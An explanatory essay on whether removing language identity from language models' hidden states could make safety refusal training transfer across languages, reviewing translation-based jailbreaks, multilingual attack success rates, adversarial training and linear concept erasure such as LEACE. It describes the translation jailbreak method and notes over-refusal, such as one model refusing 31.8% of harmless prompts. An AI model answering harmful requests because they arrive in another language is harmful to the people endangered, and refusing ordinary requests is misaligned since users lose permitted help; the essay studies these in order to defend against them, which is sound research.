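# Can erasing language identity make alignment training generalize across languages?

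## Why refusals fail in some languages, and what erasing language would mean

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them, mostly in English, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. But people write to the models in hundreds of languages, and a refusal learned in English only sometimes carries over to languages like Swahili or Slovenian. One proposed remedy is to remove information about the input's language from the model's internal state. This treats language as a nuisance attribute, a property of the input that should not affect the decision.

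That internal state consists of vectors, long lists of numbers, one for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it computed to the vector. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Its thousands of entries are unlabeled, so researchers find out what it contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$ for a hidden state $h$, and the sign gives the prediction. If a probe can identify the language of prompts it has never seen, the hidden states contain language identity, though the model may not use it.

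Models learn to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones during safety fine-tuning, a further round of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

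To test the result, researchers send the model harmful prompts and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer. Another language model usually judges the answers, so a difference of about a point between two studies means little. Any comparison of attack success rates should also include the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

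### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) describes an attack that took almost no skill. The researchers used Google Translate to put unsafe English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, sent the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4, and translated the replies back. Translating the requests raised their chance of getting past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

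GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the size of the gap between English and other languages in current models depends heavily on the model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured it in up to 60 languages. Models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the team removed the words that made each prompt harmful, translated the harmless template that remained, and filled in the blanks in the target language. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, attack success against Olmo 3.1 32B rose from 0% in the original English to an average of 13.7% in translation. Against Qwen3.5 27B, it was 0.5% in English and 0.4% in translation. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded more often in English, at 13.0%, than in translation, at 5.3%.

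Size doesn't explain the difference between Olmo and Qwen, and the difference isn't simply that the even-handed models refuse more. Qwen refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts that the team built from the same templates, so a model can have both a small gap and a low rate of false refusal, at least on these prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B does refuse more. Its attack success stayed at or below 0.4%, but it refused 31.8% of the same harmless prompts. The 31.8% figure is probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

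There is less public evidence about the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the developer interface and 99.53% in the consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. False refusals were 0% and 0.34%, respectively. Anthropic pooled results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and published no breakdown. If each language had a seventh of the prompts, the failure rate through the developer interface could in principle be 37% in one language and zero in the others, though that is unlikely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages, but all seven have far more training data than Zulu.

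*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability by asking frontier models to act as moderators and judge whether texts were harmful. Judgements were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching unsafe items without flagging safe ones. On general categories of harm, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in all 17 languages tested, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast between 0.79 and 0.87. Scores were much more uneven on a second test, built from the regulations of particular countries. Even on general harms, a high moderation score did not guarantee safe responses. Under one jailbreak attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English but 3% of the time in Chinese, where it had scored 0.82 as a moderator. The two Chinese figures are not strictly comparable, because a jailbreak prompt is harder to judge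 than a plain one. Still, a model that can recognise harmful text in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language, evidently may not refuse it.

Results from small open models cannot be assumed to apply to Claude or GPT. They matter here because altering or probing hidden states requires access to them, and outside researchers generally have that access only for open models.

### RefusEU: English-only against multilingual training

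Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot settle whether English safety data is enough. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a controlled comparison. It uses RefusEU, a dataset built for the study in 12 European languages. The paper classes six as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese) and six as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian), though most other studies would count Polish as well supplied with data. Each training example contains a harmful question, a refusal marked as the preferred answer, and a harmful reply. The test set has 1,400 questions per language, spread evenly over 14 categories of harm.

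Llama 3.1 8B already had this gap when Meta released it, giving harmful answers to 0.6% of the English questions and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. For the 70B version, the figures were 3.3% and 5.6%.

The team started the training runs from copies of these models in which other developers had disabled refusals by "abliteration". This technique averages the model's hidden states over harmful instructions and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, and its strength in the hidden states affects whether the model refuses. When that direction is removed from its computation, the model mostly complies. The team then ran DPO on different selections of languages. The table gives averages over all 12 languages.

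| Training data | Examples | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 70B | Replies in the prompt's language, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 91% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 69% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 82% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 71% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 68% |

The 70B results are what one would expect if refusals transfer badly. English-only training left attack success at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and training on all 12 languages reduced these to 1.5% and 0.7%. On the 8B model, English-only training did slightly better than the balanced set, which contradicts Krasnodębska and colleagues' own claim that the balanced set gave the lowest rates on both models.

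The English-only set is a twelfth the size of the balanced one, so some of the 70B improvement may come from more data rather than more languages. More data probably doesn't explain all of it, because attack success in Slovenian was still 11.1% after training on the high-resource set, which has six times as many examples as the English one. When the 8B model was trained on one language at a time, English worked best, leaving attack success at 0.9% in English and 6.2% in Latvian. Training on Latvian alone left it at 8.1% in Latvian and 35% in English.

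Starting from an abliterated model may also make transfer look easier than it is for a model that never learned to refuse. Abliteration deletes a direction, but much of whatever Meta's original safety training taught about other languages may survive in the rest of the weights. Training on a few thousand English examples might then reconnect old refusals instead of teaching new ones.

The 8B model had a good average, but it often replied in the wrong language, which attack success does not measure. After English-only training, it replied in the language of the question only 45% of the time for German and 23% for Slovak. An English refusal of a Slovak question counts as safe, so part of the apparent transfer may come from the model switching to English. Adding other languages to the training data did not fix this. After balanced training, which included French, only 22% of replies to French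 questions were in French. In most runs, the 70B model almost always answered in the right language.

Balanced training barely affected general knowledge but did more harm to everyday writing. It lowered scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, by 0.3 points out of 100 for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model. To measure everyday writing, GPT-OSS-120B rated replies to 50 ordinary requests per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite note. In the low-resource languages, the 70B model's score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 after balanced training, a drop that a multiple-choice exam would not detect.

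### Toxicity tuning, which did transfer

An earlier experiment on reducing toxic text, another safety behaviour, had far better results across languages than refusal training. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO with 24,576 training pairs, all in English, to make models less likely to continue a text with insults, threats or obscenity. They then tested the models in 17 languages, sampling 25 continuations per prompt and counting how often at least one was toxic. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. They attribute this proportionally smaller drop to a lighter form of training that adjusted under 2% of the parameters.

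They also worked out why in mGPT. The small network in each layer, the MLP, is a sum over units called neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $v_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state, scaled by its activation $a_j$. Li and colleagues used a linear probe for toxicity to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that fired on toxic prompts and pushed the model towards toxic words. These neurons promoted related words in several languages at once and fired on prompts in many of them. Turning them down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had suppressed the same neurons, and because the model also used them for the other languages, toxicity fell in those languages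 too.

The equation also implies that transfer should weaken when hidden states differ between languages. A neuron fires only if the hidden state points roughly along $k_j$. If a toxic Hindi prompt produces a hidden state that points elsewhere, suppressing the neurons that fire for English does little to reduce toxicity in Hindi. Consistent with this, toxicity tended to fall more in languages where a sentence's English translation was easier to find by comparing hidden states (a correlation of 0.73). It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

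The evidence is too mixed to conclude that toxicity reduction transfers across languages and refusal does not. The toxicity study included no low-resource languages, because its scoring tool does not support them, and refusal transferred well in RefusEU's 8B runs. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested those 8B models on a multilingual toxicity benchmark, English-only training gave the lowest toxicity, 0.99% compared with 2.23% for the balanced set. Refusal may still be harder to transfer. A model can suppress slurs largely by avoiding certain words, but to refuse, it must identify the purpose of a request and then produce a very different reply from the one it would otherwise have given.

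### What it would mean to erase language

Two different faults could make an English-trained refusal fail in Zulu. Safety fine-tuning may have tied refusal to features of the hidden state that come with English text, so a Zulu request doesn't trigger refusal even when the model represents its meaning accurately. Or the model may represent Zulu too poorly to encode the harm clearly. Erasing language identity before safety fine-tuning could help with the first fault, since training would have no English-specific features to tie refusal to, but it cannot fix the second. The correlation in mGPT therefore raises doubts about the proposal, because the languages that gained least were the ones with the least training data.

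No published study appears to have erased language identity and then run safety fine-tuning. People tend to describe all the related experiments as making a model "language-agnostic", which hides some real differences between them. To simplify, suppose a prompt's hidden state is a sum, $h = m + l$, where $m$ carries the meaning and $l$ carries the language, although real hidden states don't split so cleanly.

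Erasure changes the hidden states so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer recover the language, which in the picture means deleting $l$. Alignment of translations means training the model to bring the hidden states of an English prompt and its Swahili translation close together. A third option is to leave the model unchanged, find a layer where prompts group more by topic than by language, and attach a harm classifier there.

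None of these implies another. Alignment can bring every translation pair very close and still leave a small, consistent offset between English and Swahili, from which a probe can identify the language every time. Erasure can remove that offset but leave the Swahili word for "bomb" far from the English one, because the model never learned that they correspond. A harm classifier on a well-chosen layer may work in 20 languages without making the model refuse anything.

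The weakest standard for successful erasure is that no linear probe can identify the language. Imagine that English hidden states lie close to a central point and Swahili ones form a wide ring around it. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe does no better than a constant guess, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre is right nearly every time. The model's later layers are also nonlinear and could do the same. A stricter standard is that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can identify the language.

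Users and developers, though, care about behavioural invariance, which means that the model's decision to refuse stays the same when only the language changes. This does not require erasure. After balanced training in RefusEU, the 70B Llama had an attack success rate below 1.5% in each of the 12 languages, and it still answered in the language of the question at least 98.9% of the time in all of them but Italian. It could not have done that without information about which language the question was in. Erasure also does not guarantee useful invariance. If the hidden states carry no trace of language, refusal rates should be equal across languages on matched prompts, but they could be equally bad, and a given request could still get a refusal in one language and an answer in another.

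A model also needs language identity for its ordinary work. Anthropic says Claude typically responds in the language of the user's input, and a model that has lost track of that language can only guess which one to reply in. Meaning sometimes depends on the language, as with *Gift*, which means a present in English and poison in German. Whether something is harmful can also depend on it, when a phrase or a group has a local significance that translation does not convey.

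A workable version of the proposal would therefore have to erase language identity from only part of the model's computation. One could delete it in the middle layers and restore it before the model starts to write, or delete it only from the inputs to the refusal decision. If it is restored, it could still affect refusals, because the layers that determine the reply language may also complete the refusal decision.

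## Training against a language classifier

One way to remove language identity is to penalise a model during training whenever a classifier can identify the language from its hidden states. Researchers have tried this since 2016, usually to transfer a skill from English, where they had labelled examples, to a language where they had none.

### Gradient reversal

The method has three parts. An encoder turns each text into a vector. A task classifier predicts something useful from that vector, such as whether a review is positive. A language classifier predicts the language from the same vector. Only the English texts need task labels, because for the others it is enough to know the language.

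Training a neural network means working out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that is high when predictions are wrong, and then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it. The language classifier's own weights move this way, so it gets better at identifying the language. But before its training signal (the gradient) reaches the encoder, the program multiplies it by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the language harder to identify. The task classifier's gradient arrives unreversed and moves the same weights towards doing the task well. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced this trick, called gradient reversal, in 2015. With $E$ for the encoder, $T$ for the task classifier and $C$ for the language classifier, the whole procedure is

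$$\min_{E,\,T}\;\max_{C}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(E,T)-\lambda\,L_{\text{lang}}(E,C)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much task performance is traded for hiding the language. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary training on English. When it is very large, the encoder can do well on the training objective by giving every text the same vector, which removes all information about the text, including its language.

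Training is unstable because the encoder and the language classifier each keep changing what the other has to learn. If the classifier lags behind, the encoder only learns to defeat a weak classifier. If the classifier gets too far ahead, it may stop giving the encoder a useful signal. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification*, found that the encoder learned faster than the classifier, so they let the reversed gradient through only once every few batches. Performance could drop a lot if they chose the wrong number of batches.

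A different language loss worked better. The language classifier gives each text a score and learns to widen the gap between the average English score and the lower average score in the other language, while the encoder learns to shrink it. A cap on the classifier's weights keeps it from widening the gap simply by inflating the scores. The gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other, and it still gives a usable gradient when the sets don't overlap. Across 40 combinations of settings, this version was more accurate than gradient reversal, and its accuracy varied less with the settings.

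### Early gains, and some failures

Chen and colleagues trained on 650,000 English Yelp reviews and tested on Chinese hotel reviews with five possible ratings and Arabic social media posts with three possible sentiments. Every system in the table started from word vectors that already placed words with similar meanings in the two languages near each other.

| System | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
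| Same network, English training only | 29.1% | 48.0% |
| Translate the test text into English, then classify | 39.7% | 52.5% |
| Training against a language classifier | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| The adversarial model on English text | 58.7% | 75.6% |

Beating machine translation was impressive at the time, but the translation systems dated from the 2010s. The adversarial method raised Chinese accuracy from 21.7% to 34.4% even with random word vectors, which contain no information about which words correspond across languages. Guessing would give 20%. Some of the gain may have come from adapting to hotel reviews rather than to Chinese, since the two sets of reviews differed in subject as well as language.

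Tasks that need a decision about every word proved harder. In *Adversarial Neural Networks for Cross-lingual Sequence Tagging*, Adel, Bryl and colleagues (2018) transferred from Spanish to French, which should be an easy pair. With no French labels, gradient reversal raised the score for grammatical parsing from 63.35 to 64.25 out of 100. For shortening sentences by deleting words, it raised the share of sentences with every deletion correct from zero to 9.17%, about ten of the 115 test sentences. But when they added 2,000 labelled French sentences, the adversarial version did worse than ordinary training, 24.89% against 29.06%. Tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on reached only 45% accuracy, too low to be useful. The Wasserstein version, which had worked best for sentiment, did worse at parsing than no adversarial training.

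### Whether the language was gone

Better transfer doesn't show that the encoder has stopped encoding language. Chen and colleagues showed that the English and Chinese vectors had moved closer together, but did not train a new probe on them. When Adel and colleagues used alternatives to gradient reversal, the language classifier could still easily identify the language.

If a language classifier's accuracy falls to chance during adversarial training, that is weak evidence that language identity has been erased, because the encoder has adapted to that particular classifier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to hide author attributes. Their adversarial classifier fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same vectors did substantially better. The proper test is therefore to train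 a probe from scratch once the encoder has stopped changing.

Two studies ran that test for language on multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older model that encodes text in 104 languages but doesn't write replies. In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) continued the model's original training with gradient reversal at every layer. Afterwards, a linear probe on the average of a sentence's token vectors identified the language 23% of the time, down from 92% but still well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. A probe on the single token that mBERT uses to summarise a sentence was still right 80% of the time. Gradient reversal also didn't bring translations closer together. The share of sentences whose translation had the most similar averaged vector fell from 77.6% to 75.5%.

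*On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning* (Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues, 2021) tested a setup closer to the proposal for refusals, because it removed language information while teaching a task in English only. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper compared gradient reversal with a variant that trains the encoder to make the language classifier assign equal probability to every language. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over classes.

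| Training | Inference, 15 languages | Language probe, inference texts | Language probe, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fine-tuning only | 66.3 | 39.2 | 97.2 |
| With gradient reversal | 62.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| With evenly spread guesses | 62.1 | 3.4 | 54.3 |

After gradient reversal, the new probe could detect almost no language information, and transfer got worse. Part-of-speech tagging scores also fell, from 59.6 to 53.5. Limited tuning may explain some of the loss, since the team tried only 20 random settings per experiment.

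The near-zero probe scores may also overstate how much language identity was removed. The probe was linear and used training settings chosen for the task classifier, so it may have missed language information that was still there. Tanti and colleagues also grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby vectors without using labels. On the inference texts, the groups matched the languages better after gradient reversal than after plain fine-tuning, with an agreement score of 18.8% compared with 6.8%, which would be very unlikely if the language information were gone. In this experiment, the method probably reduced accuracy somewhat without fully removing language identity.

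### Newer language models and reward models

In *UniBERT*, Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues (2025) trained three small encoders on Wikipedia text in 107 languages. The training loss combined predicting hidden words (weight 0.5), imitating mBERT (0.4) and a reversed language classification loss (0.1). Fine-tuning these encoders on all available languages together, instead of one at a time, raised scores by an average of 7.72% in relative terms, compared with 1.17% for other multilingual models.

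The paper attributes its gains to the adversarial loss, but the experiment cannot support that. It included no model trained without that loss, and the comparison models were all larger, so small models may benefit more from the extra data. It also didn't include a probe to test whether the encoder's representations still identified the language. The paper describes reversing the sign of the language classifier's whole loss. If that reversal also applied to the classifier's own weights, the classifier would have learned to give wrong answers, and the encoder would have had no competent classifier to train against.

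The adversarial work closest to refusal training concerns reward models, which score a chat model's answers to guide its training. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, built one on Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. It was trained on English Reddit questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, while a Wasserstein loss pulled its vectors for English text towards those for unlabelled Korean, Thai or Chinese text. Across three subreddits and three languages, it picked the preferred answer 66.1% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% after English training alone and 50% for guessing. On this task, the adversarial method did about as well as training on labelled examples in the target language, which also gave about 66%.

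Ordinary reward models already transfer fairly well across languages, so training against a language classifier has less to add. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used reward models from one language to train chat and summarisation models in another. Human judges preferred the outputs of these models to those of the untuned models, and sometimes the foreign reward model worked better than one trained in the target language.

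Wu and Choudhury also applied their method to safety, though not across languages. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it picked the safer answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a reward model trained on the ten alone. They also used it to keep a reward model accurate as a chat model's answers changed during training, on a mix of prompts that the chat model should refuse and prompts it should answer. The method has therefore been tested across languages and on refusal, but nobody seems to have tested it on refusal across languages. The only evidence that the reward model's vectors had become language-invariant was a two-dimensional plot, which cannot rule out that a new probe could still identify the language.

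### When harmful prompts are more common in one language

The Korean texts in the Reddit experiment were translations of the English dataset, and every question had one good answer and one bad one, so each label was equally common in both languages. A safety project may not have this balance. If harmful prompts are more common in one language than the other, full invariance guarantees mistakes.

Suppose that 50% of English prompts and 10% of Swahili prompts are harmful, and that a classifier decides whether to refuse by looking only at hidden states. If those hidden states have exactly the same distribution in both languages, the classifier must refuse the same share of prompts in each. Call that share $r$. If $r$ differs from the share of prompts that are harmful, at least the difference must consist of errors. The two error rates therefore satisfy

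$$\varepsilon_{\text{En}}+\varepsilon_{\text{Sw}}\;\ge\;|0.5-r|+|r-0.1|\;\ge\;0.4$$

| Refusal rate in both languages | Lowest possible English error | Lowest possible Swahili error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% |

A classifier that is perfect in English would refuse at least 40 of every 100 Swahili prompts by mistake, which is 44% of the harmless ones. A classifier that is perfect in Swahili would miss 80% of the harmful English prompts. More data or a better model wouldn't reduce these errors.

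Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for decisions about demographic groups. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had proved a weaker one for transfer from a labelled source $S$ to an unlabelled target $T$:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

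Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance is between the distributions of labels $Y$, and the second is between the distributions of hidden states $Z$. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second. In the Swahili example with full invariance, it guarantees only that total error is at least about 7 points, instead of 40. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. They also ran gradient reversal on datasets of digit images in which the digits' frequencies differed. Accuracy on the unlabelled set rose for the first few iterations and then slowly fell, even as accuracy on the labelled set kept improving.

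The limit weakens gradually when invariance is only partial. If even the best possible probe can barely distinguish the two sets of hidden states, refusal rates can differ only slightly. For example, if the total variation distance between the two distributions of hidden states (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event) is 10 points, the errors must still sum to at least 30 points.

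A similar limit applies to a model's output. *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (Zhao, Hu and Risteski, 2020) proves that a translator using fully invariant representations must make errors if the correct translations from its two source languages are distributed differently. So if Swahili speakers ask a chat model more about farming and English speakers ask more about software, hidden states with identical distributions across the two languages cannot preserve what everyone asked.

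Training can still fail when the same share of prompts is harmful in each language. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which half the examples in each group are positive and the transformed distributions match perfectly, but the positives of one group are mapped to the same points as the negatives of the other. Any classifier that predicts positive or negative from the transformed examples then has error rates on the two groups that add up to 100%. The equivalent for refusals would be an encoder that gives harmless Swahili prompts the same vectors as harmful English ones. The language classifier cannot detect this because it isn't given harmfulness labels. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their reward model could learn a similar shortcut.

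Safety datasets with harmful prompts only in English make both problems worse. Suppose a developer combined the 2,889 harmful English questions that Krasnodębska and colleagues used with ordinary Swahili text, almost none of it harmful, and trained against a language classifier. Harm would predict the language almost perfectly, so the encoder could remove information about language only by also removing information about harm, or by representing harmless Swahili like harmful English. If it removed the language information completely, the minimum total error on this dataset would be close to 100 points. Adding an equal number of harmless English prompts would lower it to about 50. A small $\lambda$ would keep the encoder well short of full invariance, but training would still push it to make harmful and harmless text harder to distinguish.

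A better goal is to match hidden states within each class, so that harmful Swahili prompts resemble harmful English ones and harmless prompts resemble harmless ones. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes this kind of matching and calls the ordinary approach "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ. Under this goal, a probe should still predict language better than chance when label rates differ. In the 50% and 10% example, with equally many prompts in each language, knowing only whether each prompt was harmful would be enough to guess its language correctly 70% of the time. A probe that did no better than chance on such data would be a sign that information about harm had been lost.

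Matching within classes requires knowing, or estimating, which Swahili prompts are harmful. The easiest way to get these labels is to translate labelled English prompts, but then the developer could train refusals directly on the translations. When Wu and Choudhury trained an ordinary reward model on labelled examples in both English and the target language, it averaged about 68% accuracy, two percentage points higher than their adversarial method.

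## Deleting language with a linear projection

Adversarial training changes the model's weights to make language hard to detect. A simpler approach leaves the weights unchanged and uses hidden states from texts in each language to compute a fixed formula that removes language information from any new hidden state. Fitting the formula requires language labels but no harm labels, and some versions come with a proof about what they remove.

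### From subtracting averages to LEACE

The simplest version is mean-centering. For each language $\ell$, the program averages the hidden states of many sentences to get $\mu_\ell$, then subtracts that average from every hidden state in the language:

$$h' = h - \mu_\ell$$

Libovický and colleagues tried this on mBERT in the same 2019 study that tested gradient reversal. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) argues that features common to all sentences in a language, such as its frequent function words, dominate the average, while the sentences' differing meanings mostly cancel out. Centering gives every language an average of zero. But it requires knowing each text's language, and the average also includes anything else the sample texts have in common. If the Swahili sample were all farming advice, centering would also subtract some of the farming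 content.

A projection applies one formula to every text, so it doesn't need to know the language. To project a vector off a direction means to delete its component along that direction and keep the rest. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) takes the average vector of each language, sets aside what the averages share, and finds the $r$ perpendicular directions along which they differ most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $M_s$, the edit is

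$$h' = h - M_s M_s^\top h$$

The averages of $k$ languages differ along at most $k-1$ directions, so deleting all of them gives every language the same average while removing few of the space's thousands of dimensions. With a smaller $r$, some differences remain. Centering and projection are still common baselines in multilingual search, for example in *SHIFT* (2026). The projection baseline there deletes the dominant directions within each language's texts, which seems riskier because a dominant direction could as easily reflect topic as language.

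Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds its directions by training classifiers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, project the data off the direction $w$ that the classifier uses, and train a new classifier on what is left:

$$P_i = I - \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}, \qquad h' = P_n \cdots P_2 P_1 h$$

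The procedure repeats until a new linear classifier can no longer beat guessing the most common label. In a test on gender in English word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right.

INLP often deletes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced INLP's 35 rounds with one projection that removes the direction along which the two groups' averages differ. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

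*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection is enough. It proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Any edit that makes the averages equal will therefore do, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

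Here $\mu$ is the average over all languages. The matrix $W$ whitens the data by rescaling and rotating the hidden states until they vary equally in every direction. In the whitened space, $P$ picks out the part of the hidden state that is correlated with the language labels. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original. Whitening matters because an ordinary projection doesn't account for how the entries of the hidden state vary together, so it removes more than necessary. To hide 18 parts of speech in a BERT model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 and still hadn't finished.

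### What the proof leaves out

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes can readily recover attributes after existing kinds of erasure, and proposes a neural network that erases nonlinear information as well. The network's guarantees depend on assumptions about the whole population of texts, and its main demonstration concerns gender and profession in BERT, not language. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an erased attribute without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

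The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the formula. The averages may still differ in new text or in a language missing from that data.

Finally, it holds only at the layer where the formula is applied. Later layers are nonlinear, and attention can bring in language information from other tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) shows that language can reappear even in an unedited model. In a multilingual model tested on English and several Indian languages, a linear probe identified the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% by layer 18. Guessing would give 17%. Since the later layers can't create this information from nothing, it must still have been in the middle of the network, either in a nonlinear form or at token positions the probe didn't read.

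One answer is to erase at every layer, which the LEACE paper calls concept scrubbing. The formulas have to be fitted in layer order, because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states that all later layers receive. The paper tested this by scrubbing part-of-speech information. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions instead left the error at 0.69, so the model was relying on part-of-speech information. Scrubbing language identity from every layer of a chat model would probably harm its performance too.

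### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and four invented prompts have the states in the table below. Training on English alone gives the rule "refuse if the first entry is above 2". That rule misses the harmful Swahili prompt, whose first entry is 1.

The English average is (2, 0) and the Swahili average is (−0.5, 3), so the averages differ by (2.5, −3). Projecting out that direction leaves every state on a line, so a single number gives each state's position.

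| Prompt | Hidden state | Projected, balanced averages | LEACE, balanced data | Projected, harmful English and harmless Swahili only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| English, harmful | (4, 0) | 3.07 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| Swahili, harmless | (−2, 3) | 0.38 | −0.75 | 1.79 |
| Swahili, harmful | (1, 3) | 2.69 | 2.25 | 3.13 |

A rule trained on the two projected English prompts would put its cutoff halfway between them, near 1.5. It now classifies both Swahili prompts correctly, though it was trained without Swahili harm labels, which is the outcome the proposal for refusals is meant to produce. But the projection shrinks the gap between harmful and harmless English from 4 to 3.07, because the deleted direction was partly a harm direction. LEACE keeps the English gap at 4 and the Swahili gap at 3, and a cutoff of 0.75 works for both languages.

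INLP would do badly here. A classifier that maximizes the margin between the languages would use only the second entry. Deleting that entry leaves the first entries unchanged, so the English rule still misses the harmful Swahili prompt, and the language averages still differ, at 2 and −0.5. A second round would delete the first entry and leave nothing. Real hidden states have enough dimensions for many more rounds, but INLP would waste dimensions in the same way.

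Language also remains detectable after LEACE. The English prompts are 2 away from the cutoff at 0.75 and the Swahili ones are 1.5 away, so a classifier that measures this distance identifies the language every time. A linear classifier with its cutoff placed by hand at −1 would classify three of the four correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the convex losses normally used to train linear probes, such as logistic loss, but not accuracy. A linear probe trained with such a loss on these four points would give their positions no weight.

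The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer has only harmful English prompts and harmless Swahili ones. The difference between the averages is then (6, −3), which reflects both language and harm. After the projection, harmful English and harmless Swahili both map to 1.79, so no classifier can tell them apart. LEACE fitted to the same data does no better, because it makes the two averages equal and each average here is a single prompt.

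### Unequal rates of harm

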